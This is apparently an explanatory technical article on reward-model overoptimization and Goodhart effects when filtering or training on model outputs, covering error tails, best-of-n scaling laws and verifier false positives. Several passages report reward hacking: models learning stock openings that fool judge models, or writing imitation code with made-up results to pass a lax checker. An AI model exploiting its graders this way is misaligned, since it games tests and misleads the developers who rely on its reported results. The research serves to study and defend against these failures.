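
A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to detect faults much rarer than one in 16,000, but these have little effect on most filters. If a filter keeps 1% of answers, an exploit that rare can make up at most 0.6% of what it keeps. More seriously, the researchers measured the tails of the scores, not those of the errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show whether the errors are independent of quality.

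### Errors that depend on quality

Thomas and Kwa show that if a score's error is independent of an answer's quality, filtering cannot lower mean quality. Among answers with a given error x, a filter with cut-off t keeps those whose quality is at least t − x, and their mean quality cannot be lower than that of all answers. This holds for every x, so it holds for everything the filter keeps.

In the exploit example, mean quality fell from −0.02 without a filter to −0.48 with the strictest filter. This could happen only because the largest scoring errors were on bad answers.

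Dependence can do this even when every error is normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that correct and incorrect answers each have normally distributed scores. Best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse if correct answers score higher on average (μc > μw) but the scores of incorrect answers vary more (σw > σc). The highest incorrect score typically catches up with the highest correct one at about

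n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25, the crossover comes at about n = 3,000, but if it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about n = 7. The formula is a rough approximation and does not give the best n exactly, but it shows that a modest increase in the spread of incorrect answers' scores can make the crossover come at a much smaller n.

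Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for graded quality. If the scorer's errors are normally distributed but their variance depends on the answer's quality, then as n grows, the quality of the selected answers approaches whichever level has the most variable errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking an answer at random. One of the scorers that failed in their simulations ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

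Making a scorer more accurate can remove the benefit of strictness. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with variance 1. If errors are normal with variance 4 for every answer, the mean quality of kept answers grows without limit as the cut-off rises. If all errors are then removed from answers with quality below −1 or above 1, only the mediocre answers in between can score higher than they deserve, and at very high cut-offs they make up nearly all the answers kept. Kwa and colleagues state that mean quality then returns to 0. It should approach 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to pass, but it no longer grows without limit.

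Correlation between quality and error is not enough by itself to cause a reversal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow V and X to be correlated while keeping them jointly normal. If C is their covariance, the discount becomes

E[V | S] = S · (Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C).

This is still a straight line through the origin, so a stricter filter either always helps or always hurts. It hurts only if C is below −Var(V), which requires errors to vary more than quality. In that case, higher-scoring answers would be worse across the whole pool, and a small set of human ratings should be enough to detect this.

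Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which worse answers tend to receive larger errors. As the filter tightens, mean quality falls to the lowest possible value. In this construction, it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what the results on independent errors would suggest.

Checking the mean and variance of the scorer's errors would not rule out such failures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a scorer whose errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality. The errors differ only in their tails, which are thicker for worse answers. The mean quality of the answers that pass the filter still falls without limit as the filter tightens.

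These results support the objection that heavy tails matter less than which answers receive the large errors. Kwa and colleagues largely accept this. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality could not have caused the decline in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found, so if the errors were light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues think they were probably related to quality. They add that Gao and colleagues' reward models, which came from OpenAI, may have had heavier tails than the open models Kwa and colleagues tested.

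Gui and colleagues tested this more directly, using 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt that were known to be correct or incorrect. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the average answer to the same prompt. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, including Starling 7B, which lowered it by 16.5 points despite its apparently light tails.

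Gui and colleagues also looked for measures that predict where a limit on n would improve accuracy. The spread of the highest scores predicted this no better than chance, which counts against judging a scorer by the distribution of its scores alone. The scorer's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the failures almost perfectly. The faults in these scorers were evidently common enough to show up in an ordinary test, unlike the 1% of exploits in the earlier example. But the experiment used only 32 answers per prompt, so it could not test the stricter filters that would expose rarer faults.

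### Four types of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways optimizing a measure can fail into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high measure also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the same model of a goal plus normal noise, and point out that no inexact measure can avoid it. The theorems on independent heavy-tailed errors describe its most severe form. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the normal model, the correction halves every score. This gives developers an unbiased forecast of quality but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the filter keeps the same answers. With heavy-tailed errors, expected quality eventually declines as the score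 rises, so developers using Bayesian correction would reject the highest scores.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The scorer may have learned a rule that is only approximately right, and the error grows outside the range of its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has seen only cases where longer answers are better. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as it does for the 1% of exploits. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline in their experiments, because regressional Goodhart with normal noise would only have slowed improvement.

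An experiment by Gui and colleagues fits the extremal type. They gave a reward model mathematical answers without the questions and in a different chat format. The best n fell from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 accuracy was six percentage points below its peak. When they hid the questions but kept the usual format, accuracy did not decline significantly, so the unfamiliar format probably contributed.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes how the measure and the goal are related. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers is such an intervention because it changes the model that writes the next answers. Choosing among existing answers with a threshold is not, and can cause only regressional and extremal Goodhart. For example, informative answers are often long, so a filter that favours length may well pick informative ones. But a model that has learned to write at length may produce long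 answers that contain no more information.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. A reference model would do this if it learned what the scorer rewards and wrote its answers to pass the filter. Gao and colleagues considered the GPT-3-series models in their 2022 experiments too weak for this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Deliberate exploitation could make exploits much more common than they would be by accident. If 5% of answers in the earlier example were exploits, instead of 1%, the best filter would keep about a third of all answers, and their mean quality would be only 0.40.

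## Strictness when the filter is a pass/fail check

A pass/fail check has no cut-off score to raise, so developers make it stricter by requiring more of each sample: more unit tests for a program, several yes verdicts from a judge model instead of one, or a closer match to a known answer. A check can mistakenly pass a wrong sample (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative).

### How many of the kept samples are right

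Let p be the fraction of the reference model's samples that are wrong, φ the fraction of right samples that pass, and ψ the fraction of wrong samples that pass. Then (1 − p)φ of all samples are right and pass, and pψ are wrong and pass, so

share of kept samples that are right = (1 − p)φ / ((1 − p)φ + pψ).

The filter multiplies the ratio of right samples to wrong ones by φ/ψ. If samples are plentiful, the best check is therefore the one with the highest φ/ψ, whatever the model's error rate.

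Suppose half the samples are wrong, and the developers have a judge model read each sample several times, keeping it only if it passes every reading. On a single reading, the judge passes 90% of the right samples and 20% of the wrong ones. It rejects right samples at random, so each has a 90% chance of passing any reading, regardless of earlier readings. But 5% of the wrong samples contain something that makes the judge pass them every time. The other wrong samples pass at random, with a 15.8% chance on each reading, which brings the total for wrong samples to 20%.

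| Passes required | Right samples kept | Wrong samples kept | Acceptance rate | Share of kept samples that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 7.4% | 44% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 73% | 5.4% | 39% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 5.0% | 32% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 35% | 5.0% | 20% | 87.5% |

The third reading removes 27% of the wrong samples that survived two readings, and 10% of the right ones. A fourth would remove 10% of the remaining right samples but only 6% of the remaining wrong ones, because nearly all the wrong samples left by then always pass. Each reading after the third raises the share of wrong samples, and by the 29th most of the kept samples are wrong.

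Repeated readings remove random false positives but not systematic ones. If all the false positives were random, ten readings would leave almost no wrong samples. The decline in the share of right samples also depends on the judge rejecting right samples at random. If it always rejected the same 10% of them, readings after the first would remove no more right samples, and their share would level off at 94.7%.

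A majority rule discards far fewer correct samples. If the judge checks each sample ten times and the developers keep those that pass at least six times, they keep 99.8% of the correct samples, and 95.1% of what they keep is correct. No minimum number of passes can raise that second figure above 95.2%, because the judge passes some wrong samples every time.

### Adding different or harder checks

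A different check might catch the samples that always fool the first, but only if it makes different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that the errors of nine leading judge models overlap so much that their nine votes are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Harder tests catch more wrong programs. According to the survey, models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by up to 28.9% when it had 80 times as many tests. But harder tests can be wrong. In another study the survey covers, language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the time the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

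The formula also predicts that a check will do worse on hard problems, where more of the samples are wrong. With a single reading by the judge above, 82% of the kept samples are right when the model solves a problem half the time. The share falls to 33% when the model succeeds one time in ten, and to 4% at one time in a hundred. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern when human experts regraded solutions that had passed a check. Solutions were more often false positives when the model had needed more attempts to produce one that passed. Judge models underestimated the problem. Generating answers until one passes therefore keeps hard prompts in the training set, but with the least reliable answers.

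### When wrong examples outnumber right ones

Training can succeed even if some of the kept examples are wrong. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a limit for a simple case, in which a model assigns one of two labels to each input and a linear classifier then trains on the labels that pass a check. Wrong labels outnumber right ones in the kept data when pψ is greater than (1 − p)φ. Solving for p gives the error rate at which the two are equal:

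p* = φ/(φ + ψ) = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p* and gets every answer wrong if p is above it. The value of p* is 0.5 without a filter and 1 with a perfect check. Because half the samples in the judge example are wrong, the last column of its table also gives p*. With three readings, the classifier could still become perfectly accurate if the model were wrong up to 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for ten readings.

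The switch from perfect to useless is abrupt because, with only two labels, the model learns the same mistake from every wrong example for an input. Wrong text answers can differ from one another, and some are nearly right, so the limit is at best a rough guide for text.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a task with known answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Each matrix has five eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches space. A prediction counted as right if its relative error was within a set tolerance. The model generated good answers much more often than it ranked them first. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was within 1% of the true answer 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that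 close only 19.2% of the time.

In the first version of their paper, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) report results for new models trained on these predictions. The last column gives accuracy at a tolerance of 2%, regardless of which check selected the training data.

| Training data | Number of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 200,000 | 66.9% |
| Predictions without a filter | 1 million | 60.5% |
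| Predictions within 2% | 1 million | 72.1% |
| Predictions within 2% | 12 million | 80.1% |
| Predictions within 1% | 12 million | 95.1% |

The training sets in the last two rows are the same size, so the 15-point gain came from the stricter check and not from the amount of data. The stricter set took more computing time to fill. The original model comes within 2% of the true answer about two thirds of the time but within 1% only a fifth of the time, so the stricter set needs over three times as many predictions. The check compared each prediction with the true answer, so no false positives accumulated.

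The later version adds deliberate errors to the check, which still passes every prediction within 1% but also passes a set fraction of the others. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the original one at a p* of about 0.65, when the check let through roughly 54% of the wrong predictions. Feng and colleagues consider this close to the original model's error rate, as their theory predicts. But in their table that rate is nearer 80%, so the agreement looks loose. A higher p* did go with better results across the settings they tried.

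### A stronger model can be a worse selector

Feng and colleagues then turned to news summaries, where quality is a matter of degree. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, and had it summarise all of the articles. They kept 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries and fine-tuned new copies of Llama 2 on them, comparing four ways to choose:

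- by word overlap with the professional summary;
- by how probable the summary was according to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model;
- by how probable it was according to the Llama 2 model that wrote it;
- at random.

Filtering by word overlap worked best. Training on the top eighth of the summaries even beat training on all the professional ones. However, the final models were tested with the same overlap measure, which favours this method.

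The Llama 3 model wrote better summaries than the Llama 2 model, yet its selections were about as useful as random ones. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a model that beat the original. To explain this, the researchers extended φ and ψ to graded quality and found that p* tracked the results, including the failure of Llama 3. They suggest that Llama 3's judgements correlated less with the text Llama 2 produced, and that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn. They also note that self-selection used articles outside the original training set, which may account for some of the improvement. The experiment shows that a model can be good at a task without being good at filtering another model's attempts at it.

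### ReST-EM has no threshold to tune

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) adapts the ReST loop to mathematics and programming problems. The adapted version, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that also alternates between two steps. The model generates solutions, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the solutions that earned a 1. ReST's rising cut-off has no equivalent here, because every cut-off between 0 and 1 keeps the same solutions.

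Generating more solutions doesn't make this filter stricter either. More solutions pass, but the proportion that pass stays the same, and so does the selection pressure on each problem.

With a pass/fail check, researchers still have to choose how many passing solutions to keep per problem. Singh and colleagues generated 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition questions, and 64 to each problem in APPS, a programming set, and kept at most 10 per problem. If a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 3% of the time, then out of 32 attempts at each, about 29 pass on the easy problem and one on the hard one. The cap reduces that imbalance from 29:1 to 10:1, but it doesn't make the check more accurate.

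On MATH, ReST-EM raised test accuracy by 6.34 percentage points for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, and by 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2-S. On APPS, a second round made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on a small set of problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that compares only the final answer also passes solutions that reach it by luck or by mistakes that cancel out. If the developers want samples with sound reasoning, these solutions are false positives, and the error is systematic because repeating the check gives the same result. Suppose a model correctly works out 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. A quarter of its guesses are right, so about 27% of the solutions that pass are guesses.

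Some ways of generating samples make correct answers with wrong reasoning more common. When the model could not solve a problem, STaR, the forerunner of ReST, gave it the correct answer and asked for a solution that led there. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this substantially increased the number of such solutions, and they left it out of ReST-EM.

Finding solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning requires reading them. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 680 solutions to 170 mathematics questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a list of the ways flawed reasoning still led to the right answer. Human experts then judged each solution and corrected the list.

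Developers can automate the reading with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, but this introduces new errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reworded the solutions of a model trained against such a scorer, and 43% of the reward it had gained disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording rather than better logic.

### How often real checkers are wrong

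The survey reports error rates for several checkers. The last column below gives the formula's result for each one, assuming half of the samples are wrong.

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share of kept samples that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Language model as verifier, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 71% |
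| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on answers with artificial errors | 39.2% | 2.0% | 97% |

The reward model rejects far more correct answers than the language model does, but its low false positive rate would make it a much better filter. The developers would need to generate more samples to replace the correct answers it rejects. This is worthwhile only if those answers resemble the correct answers it accepts, and they may not. One verifier in the survey rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, which would tilt the training data towards easy problems.

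Rule-based answer matchers mostly err by rejecting answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Judge models more often accept wrong answers, and some are easy to fool. Single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:" raised Llama 3 70B's average false-positive rate to 80.6% and GPT-4o's to 14.6%.

Unit tests tend to accept wrong programs because they cover too few cases. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, using an extended version with about 105 tests each. Of the programs from an untrained model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. But the extra tests were sometimes wrong too. When Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had earned a reward during training but failed the extra tests, only 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of the tests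 themselves or the time limit.

### What false positives do to training

Most experiments on this use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new samples after each update and can drift towards whatever the checker accepts. Random errors do surprisingly little harm in this setting. In one study covered by the survey, a model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to 72% even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 76%. The errors did more harm to other models, one of which collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

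Systematic false positives can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and on whether answers containing it tended to be right.

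In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, training with a stricter checker produced worse final models than training with a laxer one. The laxer checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true value on either side, while the stricter one accepted them on one side only. The stricter checker therefore had fewer false positives at the start of training, so choosing between the two by counting mistakes would have led to the worse models. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the one-sided errors to guess consistently too high or too low.

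Zhang's results with ordinary unit tests are more reassuring. Zhang trained one group of models on the original MBPP tests and another on the extra tests, with the same tasks and computing time. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower, and a loss of more than about 0.75 points was ruled out. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong program, and they did not become more common during training. However, the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the training runs were short. A larger model trained for longer might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

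*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards more generally. But it compares cheaper judge models with a stronger judge, so it could miss errors they share, and it doesn't examine which kinds of error cause which outcomes. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement in this literature to differences in the kind of error, since studies that found noisy checks harmless mostly used random errors.

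In one reported case, only 25 to 39% of the answers a verifier approved were correct. Discarding every answer it rejected made training worse, but using its verdicts to give some answers more weight in a vote improved results in all 15 combinations of model and test.

Developers cannot identify false positives from the share of samples that pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the information available during this kind of training is, in general, not enough to detect them. The acceptance rate, (1 − p)φ + pψ, depends on three unknowns, so different combinations can produce the same rate. A rate of 55% could come from the judge in the example above, which accepts a fifth of the wrong samples, or from a perfect checker applied to a model that is wrong 45% of the time. To tell these apart, someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers by other means.

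## Measured overoptimization and its scaling laws

How strict a filter can usefully be depends on the scorer's errors, which developers can discover only by measuring them. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, using a gold scorer in place of human judges. They found that the quality of best-of-n answers follows a simple curve with one peak. Later studies have examined how the peak depends on the scorer, and some have found no peak in the range they tested.

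### The 2022 experiment

The reference model was a GPT-3-series model with 1.2 billion parameters, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on answers written by people. The gold scorer was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The researchers had it score pairs of the reference model's answers and always marked the higher-scoring answer as the better one, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They trained new scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these and kept the rest for testing. They left out two even smaller scorers that did hardly better than chance.

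They then used each new scorer to choose the best of n answers to a prompt, and looked up the winner's gold score. They rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1 and, for the reference model's answers, a mean of 0, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

The paper shows what a 12-million-parameter scorer chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Chosen answer | Score | Gold score |
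|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise with n, but the gold score goes up and down. A smooth pattern appears only in the average over many prompts. The gold scorer also rates the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer, so it is not a perfect judge itself.

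### The best-of-n law

Let d be the square root of the selection pressure in nats. Gao and colleagues found that the mean gold score of best-of-n answers is close to

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given scorer. They chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, to see whether the formula would predict results it had not been fitted to, and it did so well.

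The formula in terms of the pressure, K = d², is R = α√K − βK. The first term is the benefit of selection, which grows with the square root of K, as it does for normally distributed scores. The second is a loss that grows by β with every extra nat. The benefit grows ever more slowly, so the loss eventually exceeds it.

To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β.

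The peak is therefore at d = α/2β, a pressure of α²/4β² nats, and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum gold score.) The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, where the pressure is four times as high as at the peak. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones.

According to Gao and colleagues, regressional Goodhart lowers α and extremal Goodhart accounts for most of β.

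Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a formula of the same shape for light selection. They assume that selection multiplies each answer's probability by exp(t × score), the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For small K, the gain in quality is then approximately

A√K + BK, with A = √2 × (covariance of quality and score) / (standard deviation of the score).

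If quality has a standard deviation of 1, A is √2 times the correlation between quality and score. The other constant is

B = E[J·Z²] − ⅔ · E[J·Z] · E[Z³],

where J is an answer's quality relative to the average and Z is its score in standard deviations from the mean. The first term is negative if answers with extreme scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. The second corrects for lopsided scores. If quality and error are both normal, B is zero and quality never turns down, in line with the earlier calculation for normal errors. Correlation therefore determines how fast quality rises at first, but reveals nothing about when it will stop.

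Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which Gao and colleagues also extended in theory to several rounds of training. A KL penalty raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score at that divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

They found no satisfactory formula for the score being optimized. It kept rising roughly in line with d, even where the gold score was falling, so it can't be used alone to detect that quality has peaked.

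### A worked example

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25. A slope of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality, by the formula for A. The peak lies at d = 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, which corresponds to d² = 4 nats. Best-of-n applies log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which equals 4.00 at n = 147. A threshold with acceptance rate a applies log(1/a) nats, so it reaches 4 nats when a = e⁻⁴, or 1.8%.

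| Filter | Selection pressure (nats) | Gain in quality | Threshold with the same pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Top 53% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 0.83 | Top 25% |
| Best-of-25 | 2.26 | 0.94 | Top 10% |
| Best-of-147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | Top 1.8% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | Top 0.27% |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | Top 0.005% |

The curve is flat near its top, so best-of-25 achieves 94% of the largest possible gain with about a sixth of the answers that best-of-147 requires. The best n is very sensitive to the constants. It would be about 1,400 if β were 0.2 instead of 0.25, and 43 if β were 0.3. Yet a developer who used best-of-147 in either case would lose only 4% of the achievable gain.

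The last column gives the best acceptance rate only if filtering by a threshold follows the same curve as best-of-n, which nobody has shown. Gao and colleagues found different curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and Choi and colleagues note that selection rules with equal KL divergence can produce different gains.

A threshold that keeps the top 1.8% of answers makes each of them 55 times as common, whereas best-of-147 makes the highest-scoring answers almost 147 times as common. The top 0.1% of answers therefore make up 14% of the answers best-of-147 selects, but 5% of those the threshold keeps. If the scorer's worst errors lie in that top 0.1%, they will do more harm under best-of-147.

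In the earlier example with one exploit in a hundred answers, quality peaked at about 2.3 nats for a threshold but at 1.5 nats, or n = 11, for best-of-n. A developer who found the best n and converted it into a threshold with the same pressure would keep 23% of the answers instead of the optimal 10%, and get a mean quality of 0.82 instead of 0.945.

### Scorer size, scorer data and model size

Larger scorers did better in the 2022 experiment. With the training data held at 90,000 comparisons, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the scorer's number of parameters. The loss constant β fell as scorers grew, so quality declined only after more selection. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a scorer of a given size.

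More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the constants followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size stayed close to chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. A scorer that always gives even odds has a loss of 0.693 on the test comparisons (lower is better). Scorers trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the average only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

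Gao and colleagues suspected that two scorers with the same test loss would be equally robust to selection, regardless of their size or training data. The results supported this only weakly.

To test the effect of the reference model's size, they compared the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, although one might have expected the larger model to exploit the scorer's weaknesses sooner. The gap between score and gold score was also almost the same.

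### A limit set by the scorer's data

Aouad and colleagues set out to supply the missing law for data. Their 2026 paper proposes that the largest achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the selection pressure in nats. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is well below log M, stricter selection brings better answers. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain too little information to justify more selection.

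They prove a precise version for a simplified world. It contains a large number of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable. The training data consist of M pairs of answers with a note of which was better, and the reference model chooses among suitable answers without any knowledge of their rewards. Under these assumptions,

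gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof derives one limit from the pressure and another from the data.

The limit from the pressure rests on a general inequality. For any quantity f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of eᶠ. Take f to be t(R − μ), where R is the chosen answer's reward and t is any positive number. The reference model chooses blindly, so R is normally distributed under it, and the logarithm of the average of eᶠ is t²σ²/2. The inequality becomes

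t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives the familiar limit K/t + tσ²/2, whose smallest value is σ√(2K).

The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Nothing is known about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average, μ, and choosing it brings no gain. Any gain must come from the compared answers that suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. Even someone who knew the exact rewards of these answers could do no better than pick the best one.

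Let Z be how far the best of them exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of eᵗᶻ is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of this, which gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the limit from the pressure with K replaced by log(1 + 2pM), and the same choice of t reduces it to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

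Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. Selecting from this ranking within the permitted pressure gives a gain of about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))) when K and the logarithm are large. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. If the labels are noisy, the gain still grows in the same form, but averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

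The pressure a scorer can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of its data. If p is 1%, the data stop helping at log(601), or 6.4 nats, with 30,000 comparisons, and at 8.7 nats with 300,000. Ten times the data adds 2.3 nats and raises the upper limit on the gain only from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations.

This increase looks larger when expressed as a filter setting. Best-of-n applies about log n − 1 nats, so adding 2.3 nats means multiplying n by ten. For a threshold, it means dividing the acceptance rate by ten. These tenfold changes are the most the theory permits. In the construction that compares every pair, the supported pressure grows with the logarithm of √M, so ten times the data would justify only about three times the n.

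The proof assumes that one answer's reward cannot be used to predict another's. Real scorers are useful because they generalise from the answers they were trained on to new ones, and the theory represents this only through p, which nobody has measured. A developer therefore cannot use the formula to choose n for a scorer trained on, for example, 50,000 comparisons.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had given chatbots. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and had every scorer select the best of n, for n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of 8 nats). For each scorer, they recorded the highest mean gold score at any n.

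They fitted four formulas to these peaks, each with two adjustable constants. For the smallest scorer with noiseless labels, the formula based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Replacing best-of-n with exponential reweighting gave much the same results.

They also trained scorers on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The √log M formula explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation in these results. For the smallest scorer, log M fitted them very slightly better, but none of the four tests with that scorer, with or without noise, showed a statistically significant difference between the two formulas. For the larger scorers with noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

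The near-tie is unsurprising because √log M is almost linear in log M as M goes from 600 to 300,000. Log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over that range, and halfway along, the two formulas differ by only about 4% of the total rise. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but barely distinguish √log M from log M. Under either of these logarithmic formulas, each tenfold increase in data adds a roughly similar amount to the best achievable quality.

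Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the fits about filter strictness. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of each peak, not the n at which it occurred, so the rule that pressure should grow like log M comes from the theory, not from the fits. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest data set covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. The improvement may have come from the wider range of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons, so a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

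### Later experiments and missing peaks

According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing against a fixed reward model improves true quality at first, but quality then often begins to fall. Some later experiments have not found this fall.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n up to n = 256, or 4.5 nats, on 1,000 prompts. The reference models and scorers came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The gold score, the average of two larger reward models, never began to decline over the range they tested.

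The score still overstated the improvement. Wang and colleagues measured the score and the gold score in standard deviations, then calculated the share of the rise in score that was not matched by a rise in gold score. At n = 64, this share was 42% for scorers trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Extra data therefore made selection more worthwhile well before any peak. The share was almost the same whether or not the scorer and the reference model came from the same family.

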